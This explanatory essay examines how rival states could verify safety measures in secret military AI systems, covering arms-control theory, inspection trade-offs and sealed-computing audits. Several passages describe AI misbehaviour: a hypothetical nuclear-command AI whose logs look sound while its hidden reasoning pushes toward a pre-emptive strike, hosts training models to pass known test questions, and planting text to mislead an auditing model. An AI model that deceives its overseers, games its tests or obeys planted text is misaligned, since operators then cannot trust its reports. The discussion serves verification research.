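# Verifying that safety measures are built into AI systems under national-security secrecy

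## What would have to be confirmed, and what secrecy hides

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments have done this for decades with missiles and warheads. Researchers now ask whether it could extend to military artificial intelligence, and in particular whether a state could show a rival that its most sensitive AI systems carry agreed safety measures. These are features or procedures that keep a system from causing unintended or unauthorised harm. Each state has a reason to want this evidence from the other, since a malfunction on either side could look like an attack, but each also has reasons to keep its own systems secret.

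*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), builds on the United Nations definition of verification as the "collection, collation and analysis of information" to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. It defines AI verification as the process of determining whether countries' AI systems comply with a treaty. Mittelsteadt cautions that computer scientists use "verification" to mean analyzing whether software behaves as expected. The two meanings overlap for a treaty on safety measures, because the obligation is that the software behave in a certain way.

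The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the most capable AI models, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, including the use of agreed safety tests. Its definition, unlike Mittelsteadt's, requires that the checking compromise neither the security of the AI system nor proprietary information. That condition is hard to meet because access that shows compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

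### Models, weights and classified networks

The kind of AI model that now interests militaries consists mostly of many billions of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a developer feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights until the outputs improve. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. But an engineer who opens the file of weights sees only numbers, with no written rules such as "refuse forged orders".

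AI models usually change after their initial training. Developers fine-tune them, giving them a shorter round of training on chosen examples, which can add a skill or add or remove a habit of refusing certain requests. Operators also make changes without changing the model's weights. They rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives, connect it to new sources of data, or replace the software that carries its outputs to other machines. An agreement on safety has to cover the whole system, including the model, its instructions, its data sources and the software around it.

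A classified network is a government computer network that handles secret information and that only cleared people may use. In May 2026 the US War Department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, would supply AI for its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term, covers more tightly restricted material. One stated purpose is to "augment warfighter decision-making". Federal News Network found it unclear how the department would use the tools, and outsiders can seldom expect to learn more.

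### Measures outside and inside the model

An external measure is ordinary software, hardware or procedure outside the model that an engineer can inspect, such as a lock on the model's outputs, a log or a required human signature. An internal measure is a disposition trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse unauthorised orders. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges their techniques inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to another party.

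By OpenAI's account, both external and internal measures already exist on classified networks. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes external measures that the company runs itself: classifiers (programs that sort a model's inputs or outputs into allowed and forbidden), cloud-only deployment (which keeps the models off devices such as drones), and cleared OpenAI staff in the loop. The internal measure is safety training, and the company declines to supply models without it. The company says this arrangement lets it check independently that the department stays within the agreed limits. But here a supplier is checking its own government, with staff whom that government has cleared. A rival state would have neither the clearance nor control of the software.

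Suppose two rival states agree that any AI model advising on the release of weapons must have a two-person lock, a tamper-evident log, and training to refuse unauthorised orders.

The lock stands between the model and the weapons. It holds each order the model produces until two people have each entered a code, and discards the order if they do not. Its operation does not depend on what happens inside the model.

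The log records what the model received, what it produced and who entered codes. Engineers can make it tamper-evident by adding to each entry a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short string computed from the entry, and it comes out quite different if anyone alters a single character, so a rewritten entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. An operator could hide the change by recomputing the whole chain, so the other side needs to hold a recent hash for comparison.

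The refusal training is internal. The developer trains the model to decline orders that lack proper authority and tests it with genuine and forged orders before it enters service.

Refusal training may still be necessary even with a good lock. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI in a nuclear command system produces logs full of secure authentications and confirmations from an ally. Its actual reasoning discounts the ally's confirmation, brings in unauthorised threat assessments and ends in a recommendation for a pre-emptive strike. Two officers might still enter their codes on this bad advice, even though the lock and the log both worked as designed.

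### Five questions for an overseer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the AI activity a state declares complies with the rules, and the second is to confirm that there is no undeclared activity. If both are confirmed, everything within the agreement's scope complies. The paper divides the first task again, because a state might make a false declaration or might honestly declare something that breaks the rules.

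Applying this to the weapons example gives most of the questions an overseer must ask. Checking that a declared system has the required property means asking both whether the lock exists and whether it works. Checking that the declaration is accurate means asking whether the model inspectors test is the one officers use. Software also changes after inspectors leave, so the overseer must ask whether the answers still hold.

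1. Is the measure present?
2. Does it work?
3. Is the tested system the one in use?
4. Does the measure survive updates?
5. Are there undeclared systems without it?

The lock is the easiest measure to confirm as present. An inspector would read the design documents and then the code, and trace every route by which an instruction can reach the weapon. To limit how much the host must open, Mittelsteadt proposes making the part of a drone that releases weapons a "verification zone", open to inspectors, while the operating system, fuel management and anything else sensitive stay closed in "quarantine zones". If the weapon accepts commands from a closed zone, inspectors must assume that an AI could be sending them. If every command must go through an open checkpoint that accepts only a human source, the system passes. The scheme would suit a two-person lock well, though Mittelsteadt grants that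 many existing systems may be too interconnected to divide this way, and that greater transparency brings greater cyber risk. A rival who reads the lock's code may find its faults. To confirm that the refusal training is present, inspectors would need training records, which expose the developer's methods and the kinds of forged order that the state fears most.

Once inspectors find a lock in the design, they still have to confirm that it works. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, rates safeguards on four levels. At the first, the safeguard exists and is documented. At the second, reviewers have checked the design, including that no path the model controls bypasses the safeguard. The third requires measured performance against thresholds fixed in advance, and the fourth requires an independent party to verify those measurements, so a team that tests its own safeguard can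 reach only the third. The lock is fairly simple to test. Testers send orders with no code, one code or an expired code and check whether any get through. Testing the refusal training takes a great many forged orders, realistic enough for the model's answers to be informative, and a realistic order names targets, units and procedures. The results also reveal what the model can do and, worse for the host, where it is weak, since a report that a certain phrasing defeats the refusals would give the rival that phrasing.

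Inspectors also need to keep some of their test questions secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, points out that a host who knows the questions in advance can train a model to pass them while defying their intent, and that some questions, such as those about biological weapons, contain dangerous knowledge. Developers today generally let outside evaluators do no more than question a model and read its answers. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour are not enough. Fujimoto and Benz go further, arguing that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

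Even if the tests go well, they cover only one copy of one model, and the host may run another. Inspectors could check by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights loaded on the machines in the command post. Getting the second hash requires access to operational hardware, which exposes how many copies run, on what machines and for which units. Some chips can sign a statement about which program they ran, which would spare the host a visit if the rival trusts the chip.

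A match also holds only for the day the inspectors make it. Mittelsteadt notes that a state could change the code immediately after an inspection, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding about an AI system may mislead within days or weeks. Honest states also change their systems quickly. In September 2026, Pentagon official Emil Michael estimated that the US military had moved about 90% of its classified systems off Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). An inspection report from that spring would have described models that most of those systems no longer used.

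A two-person lock might survive a switch to a new model, because it sits outside the model. Somebody would have to repeat the refusal training and test the result, because the new model has new weights. To keep up, an overseer would need either repeated tests and records of every update, or a permanent monitor. A rival could use any of these to see when the host repairs its systems and how fast it improves them. Similarly, Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that when computing power is monitored, even a series of summary reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

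Undeclared systems are the hardest part of the example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for many kinds of claim, but says that monitoring every running copy of a model is difficult because the overseer must know about all of them. One remedy it offers is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it. This may not work for a weapons adviser, which may have to run in a bunker or on a ship.

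Baker and colleagues limit their framework to activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, but concede that smaller deployments can also be dangerous. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* describes a lack of separation between commercial models and those in military use, so a state could use an ordinary commercial model in an unlisted role without building anything special. Baker and colleagues observe that a state intent on cheating will target the weakest check. Even a flawless inspection of the declared systems would do little if an undeclared one lacked the safety measures.

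### What each kind of access gives away

Some kinds of access are much less sensitive for the host than others. Baker and colleagues consider declaring weights and algorithms far more sensitive than declaring where data centres are. Locations could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Mittelsteadt expects inspecting hardware to reveal less than reading code, since an inspector cannot easily see a chip's design secrets with the naked eye. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, likewise finds that reporting duties transfer from arms control to AI more readily than deep access to systems and training data. Unfortunately, the less sensitive kinds of access mostly help inspectors check whether a measure exists and where systems are, and help much less in checking whether the measure works.

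| Access | What it helps to establish in the example | What else it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | That the design includes the lock, the log and the refusal training; what each update changed | Procedures for releasing weapons; training methods |
| Staff interviews | That crews use the lock; hints of undeclared systems | Identities and roles; unrelated secret programmes |
| Code | That no route leads around the lock or the log | Faults that a rival could attack |
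| Weights | That the tested model is the one in use; closer study of the refusals | The model itself, if copied, and inputs that defeat it |
| Test results | That the lock holds and the model refuses forged orders | Capability, failure rates, and targets named in test orders |
| Hardware | Which machines can send commands to the weapons; which model they run | Number of copies, links to military units, computing capacity |
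| Sites | Whether undeclared systems exist | Locations for targeting; which facilities do secret work |

How much of this an overseer needs depends on how much deception it must rule out. Brundage and colleagues, who write about audits of AI companies, set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only the highest level lets them rule out deception about anything that matters. The access proposed grows with each level and includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Companies usually invite their auditors in, but rival states need inspectors because either side might deliberately deceive the other, so the highest level is the relevant one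 for them.

### The contrast with missiles and computing power

Inspectors had less to confirm under missile treaties. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They didn't need to know how the guidance worked, and any trained expert could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz think AI systems have no analogous method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. They are right about the refusal training, but their claim is too broad for the lock. If the only wires from the model's computer to the weapon run through the lock, an inspector can see that without opening the rest of the computer.

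Computing power resembles missiles more closely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board favours verifying it because training the most capable models takes large numbers of chips, which fill buildings, draw electricity and can be counted. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from a single manufacturer, TSMC. Inspectors could attach tamper-detecting power meters to a data centre and measure how heavily it is being used without seeing any code. Daley doubts that even this would be harmless, because inspectors could still learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work.

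The board also states that such meters cannot show anything internal to the computation. That may be acceptable for a limit on the size of training runs, and it is an advantage for secrecy, but it is a serious gap for the three protections in the example. A rival could learn from power readings and chip counts that a large training run took place, but not whether the resulting model, installed months later on a few machines in a command post, has a lock between it and the weapons, or how it responds to a forged order.

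## The view that rivals will not open secret AI systems to inspection

To confirm that an AI weapons adviser has a working lock or sound refusal training, an overseer would need access to the system itself. Several arms control scholars expect rivals to refuse that access. They argue that even a state that has installed every agreed safety measure might turn inspectors away, for fear of what else the inspectors would learn.

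### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), political scientists Coe and Vaynman examine why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though both could save money by doing so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can show that it is complying by letting its rival inspect its weapons programs. They set out to explain why states don't allow such inspections.

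Their model has two states bargaining over a dispute. One could build a new weapon, and the other watches and may respond by arming or attacking. In each period the first state decides whether to attempt the weapon, at a cost k and with a chance λ of success. If the attempt fails, the watcher notices it with probability τ. That probability is higher if the first state opens itself to monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors. Otherwise the watcher has only national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence. In slightly simplified notation, the first state will keep the deal only if

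δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. W is the cheater's expected payoff once it has the weapon, V is its expected payoff after the deal breaks down, and δ discounts payoffs that arrive a period later. On the left, S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. A cheater forfeits its reward if the watcher notices a failed attempt or if the weapon works, since the cheater will then reveal it to gain leverage. The faster a state can build the weapon and the more the weapon would shift the balance of power, the higher τ has to be. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ the transparency requirement.

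They add a security requirement, which limits how much access inspectors can have. Inspectors looking for a banned weapon also see other things that may improve the watcher's chances in a conflict. Past some level of access, the watcher would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. The host foresees this and refuses to allow that much access. If deterring cheating requires more access than this limit allows, no level of access suits both sides, and they can agree only on things that national technical means can check.

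Surprisingly, the two states in Coe and Vaynman's model could always reach a deal if inspection revealed only whether the host was complying, however tempting cheating was and even if monitoring were imperfect. The obstacle in the model is therefore the other information that inspection reveals, more than mistrust itself. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm, as two AI powers could.

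The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the states want to limit and which other secrets are nearby. Inspection has to be more intrusive when the item is small, looks civilian, and can be produced quickly at many sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. The second ban is much harder to inspect safely. A two-person lock for an AI adviser resembles the second case, because it is software that an engineer could disable quickly and it sits in a command post among the secrets a military guards most closely.

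### A simplified illustration

The numbers below are invented, and the arithmetic leaves out most of Coe and Vaynman's model, but it shows how the two requirements can conflict.

Suppose a state gains 3 by secretly leaving out an agreed safety measure, perhaps because its AI then reacts faster, and loses 2 if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is p, the state's expected gain from cheating is 3(1 − p) − 2p. This falls to zero at p = 0.6, so the other side needs at least a 0.6 chance of catching the state to remove its incentive to cheat.

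Suppose the access that gives a 0.6 chance of detecting cheating also exposes secrets worth 5 to the host, and the agreement is worth 4 to it. The host would lose 1 by signing, so it would refuse. It could offer less access, but then it would gain by cheating, and the other side would have no reason to sign. If a filter kept the chance of detection at 0.6 but cut the exposure to 2, the host would gain 2 by signing, and both sides would agree.

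The other numbers matter as much. If cheating gained 8, the threshold would rise to 0.8. If the penalty were 6 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to about 0.33, and lighter access might be enough. The gain from cheating may be smaller for safety measures than for forbidden weapons. A state that breaks a missile limit gets more missiles, while a state that removes its own two-person lock gets some speed and a greater risk that its AI will act without authority. Coe and Vaynman's evidence is about weapons, so it doesn't show how strong the temptation to remove safety measures would be.

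### The evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. The United States was then trying to bring down Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning how he was protected. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to his security, including the presidential palaces.

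Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq. If AI inspections follow the same pattern, a rival whose inspectors are refused entry will learn very little from the refusal about whether the safety measures are there.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and spies could follow the work. The same powers failed to limit air and land forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspection partly because some of its stocks of war material had, in the Admiralty's words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level". It feared that France would stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack if it saw the shortage. A government whose military AI performs badly in tests would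 have a similar motive to hide its weakness.

A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but put more American secrets at risk. Most later Cold War arms agreements covered weapons for which each side could count the other's weapons on its own. The superpowers accepted inspections when they judged this trade-off to be mild, as they did for intermediate-range missiles after negotiators narrowed what inspectors could see.

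Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. This is the share of arming that took place where the trade-off appeared, and the trade-off need not have caused all of it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. But historical records also support the explanation. British and American officials recorded their fear of inspection at the time, and Saddam discussed the same danger on tapes that were later captured.

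### Where military AI falls

Vaynman later worked with Tristan Volpe on which technologies make the trade-off worst. They summarise the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The argument depends mainly on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector might learn beyond the subject of the agreement.

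| | Few uses | Many uses across forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with national technical means or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections necessary, but tolerable | Cyber weapons, modern space systems, AI: the "dead zone" |

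The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which. States have put up with this because inspectors learn little there about the state's tanks, aircraft or war plans.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI at the unfavourable end of both scales. The software that manages a company's supply chain can also direct military logistics, and they expect that armed forces could convert some civilian AI systems in hours rather than months. They compare AI to electricity because it changes the many technologies that use it. An inspector who studied a military model's algorithms, training data and uses might therefore learn about many weapons and commercial products. For this reason they reject an "IAEA for AI", a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

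This argument needs some adjustment for an agreement on safety measures. If a state declares that a system advises on the release of weapons, nobody has to work out whether it is military, so low distinguishability matters mostly in the search for undeclared systems. High integration remains a problem even for the declared system, particularly if the same model also analyses intelligence or plans operations.

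Vaynman and Volpe also think governments could move military AI out of the dead zone. They cite the superpowers' rockets, which once looked much alike whether they carried warheads or satellites. Planners then put the missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack and left the space rockets on open pads, which made the two easy to tell apart. Governments could likewise run military AI on distinct hardware and isolated networks, or require it to carry verifiable safety measures that civilian models lack. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards and audit compliance. This would help with distinguishability but do much less about integration, and the audits would need some of the access that, on this view, states will refuse.

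### What great powers have accepted so far

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) write in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything similarly invasive. They expect AI to make matters worse where it overlaps with cyber weapons, which are useful almost entirely because they are secret. Inspectors can count artillery shells without making them less explosive, but a cyber weapon loses much of its value once a rival knows about it. Revealing to a rival the inputs that defeat an AI adviser's refusal training would be just as damaging, even though the adviser is not itself a cyber weapon.

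Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that major powers have never clearly agreed to limit their development of a powerful weapon without a substitute for it. They respond to the obvious counterexamples. States that gave up biological weapons had more useful nuclear ones, and the treaty had no verification provisions. The ban on nuclear weapons in space covered deployment, which was easy to observe and not thought very effective. The limits on missile defence applied to a technology that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once the technology looked viable.

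This last claim is hard to test, because anyone can say afterwards that a technology states gave up wasn't powerful or had a substitute. It is also about giving up a capability, whereas two states that agreed on a lock, a log and refusal training would both keep their weapons advisers. The lack of precedent is therefore weaker evidence against such an agreement than against a ban. The absence of intrusive inspections is more relevant. The Chemical Weapons Convention does authorise "challenge inspections", but Baker and colleagues note that nobody has ever conducted one.

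Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that a monitoring state has to discover a violation early enough to respond. It may have months with a large training run, but almost no time if an operator switches off a two-person lock in the middle of a crisis, as could happen. They add that the American officials and scientists who studied nuclear control in 1946 did not think a system based on inspection could provide security, and proposed an international monopoly instead.

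Chatham House, the London policy institute, states that China "cannot accept verification provisions" that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no reason to bind its AI companies by treaty, because it can regulate them at home. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both at present, and that a serious system of governance may emerge only after a crisis. This is a political judgement and does not describe an offer that Beijing has turned down. Withholding the weights would not necessarily stop an inspector from testing the lock, although it would probably prevent a close study of the refusal training.

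### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley argued in August 2026 that better instruments can worsen the problem as well as help solve it. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power. He assumes that both want the warning this would give, and concedes that a state expecting a lasting lead would not want it.

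A host that fears what the monitor could infer from compliance data restricts that data, which leaves the monitor less sure that the host is complying. The monitor can recover some certainty with better analysis, much of it done by AI, but the same analysis reveals more secrets in data that looked harmless. The monitor can also store the data and reanalyze it years later with stronger tools. A cautious host therefore assumes the worst about any access it grants, while the monitor asks for more access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

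Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability. The evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else, both technically and under the inspecting body's rules, and the host must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they were not meant to see is not enough. Daley acknowledges that this is far from proven. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but whether a whole system could withstand a hostile state is still conjecture. No filter can control what intelligence services work out from other sources.

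His example is computing power, for which a monitor might need only a number. The feedback loop would probably be faster for refusal training, because each extra test that reassures the inspector also exposes more of the model's weak points.

### Who decides what is adequate

Even a good filter leaves some doubt, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Gallagher (1990) asked why states had agreed on verification for some arms-control accords and not for others in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*. Daley concludes from Gallagher's history of the subject that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers and politicians choose within it. In early 1963, for example, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven, but seismologists had not set either number.

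The dispute over cavity decoupling is an example. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. The effect is real, but judging whether it would work in practice required uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a ban. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to use and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides had technical points, but the science did not settle which standard of verification to adopt.

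Opponents would find refusal training much easier to challenge. Suppose a model refuses 9,990 of 10,000 forged orders. No theorem establishes whether that is adequate for a system that advises on the release of weapons, and a sceptical legislator could always ask about the orders that nobody thought to test. Studying the model's inner workings would not settle the argument either, since Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept. Daley describes a cycle in which opponents at home use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more intrusive access and makes the host more afraid of spying.

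Daley suggests that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, and agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to consider. Seismologists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades. He expects such measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

### What could shift the trade-off

The best reply to the pessimists comes from Coe and Vaynman themselves, whose model does not fix how much an inspection must reveal. Satellites let the superpowers count missiles without inspectors, and negotiators later found a sensor that could identify a banned missile without showing the design of the permitted ones. A neutral inspectorate could also help by reporting only whether a state was complying, though the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a host might not trust one. Open societies give away less in an inspection because outsiders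 already know more about them, but this helps little when the AI systems are classified.

For AI, the main hope is cryptography and other filtering tools that would show only whether a system complies. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this possibility seriously but note that a rival will believe the result only if it can examine how the tool works, which may show it how to interfere with the tool. Baker and colleagues add that existing work on one family of cryptographic proofs does not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

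The pessimists' view is well supported as a description of access today, but less so as a claim that no form of access could ever work. The clearest refutation would be a great power letting a rival, or inspectors the rival trusts, examine a secret AI system closely enough to deter cheating, and continuing to do so when relations worsened. Audits of private companies and inspections of weaker states would not count, because neither involves a great power exposing its own forces to an enemy.

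A joint trial on a mock weapons adviser would provide weaker evidence but be much easier to arrange. One team would secretly remove safety measures to see how often the inspectors noticed, while another would try to extract as many secrets as it could from the inspectors' data. If the inspectors caught most of the cheating and the second team learned little, the trial would show that some level of access can suit both sides, at least for the measure tested. If both governments still refused inspections, the reason would have to be something other than the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. The two-person lock is more likely to pass than the refusal training, because inspectors can test it with dummy orders that name no real target, without learning how the model arrives at its advice.

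## The view that compliance can be proved without revealing the system

Several research groups accept most of this account of how inspection works today but draw a different conclusion. They argue that a rival needs only a reliable answer to a narrow question, such as whether the weapons adviser refuses forged orders, and does not need to see the weights, the code or the test orders. If a machine that neither side could tamper with examined the secret material and released only the answer, the host could prove compliance without revealing anything else. Nuclear scientists have tried to do something similar with warheads.

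Two long studies from 2025 make the case. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for their most sensitive work, and that a treaty may have to govern this work in detail. They also assume that developers will be able to spread a training run across many small data centres, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. They conclude that, even under these difficult conditions, states could verify rules on what happens in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but not today. They are much less hopeful about weapons.

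The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion about large-scale computing, with more engineering detail. It acknowledges that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies it relies on.

### Recording devices and a neutral data centre

The Oxford design needs hardware in two places. One is the host's data centre, where equipment continuously records what the AI chips do, but the rival receives only commitments. A commitment is a short digital fingerprint of a file, such as the hashes that protect the log in the weapons example. It binds the host to the file's exact contents without revealing them.

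The other site is a neutral data centre that the two states build, maintain and guard together. Neither state can read its contents. When the rival wants to check something, the host loads the original files there. The machines confirm that the files match the commitments, run a program that tests them against the agreed rules, and release only the verdict. Harack and colleagues call the ideal "verifiable confidential computing" and concede that no real system will fully achieve it.

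The proposal includes two ways to produce the commitments. One uses trusted execution environments, which some leading AI chips already contain. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program the chip's operator can't read or alter, provided the hardware is sound. It can also issue an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program or model it ran. The other way leaves the AI chips unchanged and puts devices on the network cables to compute a commitment for all the data that passes. Inspectors would have to make sure that the data never has another way out.

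Adding new monitoring features to AI chips looks much harder. It would probably need help from firms such as Nvidia and Huawei, and it would take several years for enough data centres to have the new chips. A rival would also find it hard to trust them, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices on cables can be simpler, and older factories can make them while both sides watch. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design and install these devices in as little as several months, but admit that nobody yet knows what the cable method would cost, or how long it would take, across many data centres.

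### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully.

| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Traces of what each chip did, the most detailed evidence of the six | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side may not trust |
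| Network taps | The data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared use; some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, which show whether the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done | Probably needs separate trusted computers to repeat samples of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff on any kind of violation | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
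| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Evidence that does not need the host's cooperation | Hard for third parties to check; uncertain reach |

The layers are largely independent, so several weak ones can together give a good enough chance of detection. In the invented example from the previous section, the other side needed a 60% chance of catching a missing safety measure. Two independent layers that each caught 40% of cheating would be enough, because a cheater would escape both only 36% of the time and be caught the other 64%. The combined chance is lower if one trick defeats both layers. For example, a hidden cable might defeat a tap and also help to conceal where the results of unexplained work went.

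Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors. The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but they may be weakest in a classified weapons programme, which employs fewer people than a commercial AI company and chooses them partly for their discretion.

### The weapons adviser, step by step

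The tools for a full chain of verification come from separate projects, but they fit together well enough to trace the weapons adviser through every step.

The host first commits to the adviser by giving the rival hashes of the model's weights, its standing instructions, and the code of the lock and the log. The host then cannot swap one file for another without producing a mismatch, though the hashes prove nothing about safety. For this step, the two sides need to trust only the mathematics of the hash function.

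#### Testing in a sealed environment

The next step tests the refusal training. The host loads the encrypted weights into a trusted execution environment in the neutral data centre, and the rival loads its forged orders in the same way. The software inside checks the weights against the commitment, gives the model the orders and counts the refusals. The host does not see the orders, and the rival sees neither the weights nor the individual answers.

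Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of this step. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, inside a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The environment had so little memory that they had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for an uncompressed copy on a graphics chip. The sealed version processed fewer than two tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on the graphics chip.

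This overhead matters less for an occasional safety test than for everyday use. At the prototype's speed, 10,000 refusals of 100 tokens each would take one machine about six days and cost roughly $60. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with their own sealed environments to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. Model size is a bigger obstacle, because the largest models need several graphics chips and the sealed environments available to them could not span that many. A rival would also want the test run on the full model, because compression might change which orders the model refuses.

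The lock and the log are software, so the rival would learn more if someone read their code. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives this job to a language model inside a sealed environment. The rival sends questions, the model searches the host's files, and a filter limits each answer to true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron tested this on 21 published computer science papers and their code, asking among other things whether the code did what the paper described. When each program was paired with the wrong paper, the system answered false every time.

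The result closest to the weapons example came from a check of Rowstron's own project. An early draft of the paper described limits on how many questions a rival could ask, but Rowstron had not yet coded them, and the auditing model reported that they were missing. A two-person lock that appeared in the design documents but not in the software would be the same kind of fault.

The experiment was still some way from what two rival states would need. Rowstron only emulated the sealed environment, and the auditing model was Google's Gemini, running remotely, so the files were visible to an outside company. The system was also inconsistent on questions of judgement, such as whether code seemed complete. When Rowstron switched the papers but kept the code the same, 18 of these answers changed. A dishonest host could also plant text in its files that misleads the model. This would leave a signed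 record, which Rowstron thinks would be an adequate deterrent where contracts or courts apply, but rival states have less to fear from a lawsuit. Finally, reading the code cannot show that the lock is the only thing wired to the weapon, so an inspector would still have to check the weapon in person.

#### Signing the result

The sealed environment then attests the result by signing a statement that ties together the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, so neither side can alter the outcome later. The rival now has evidence that the measures are present and work, as far as a passed test can show this. The rival still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, since anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could forge the statement.

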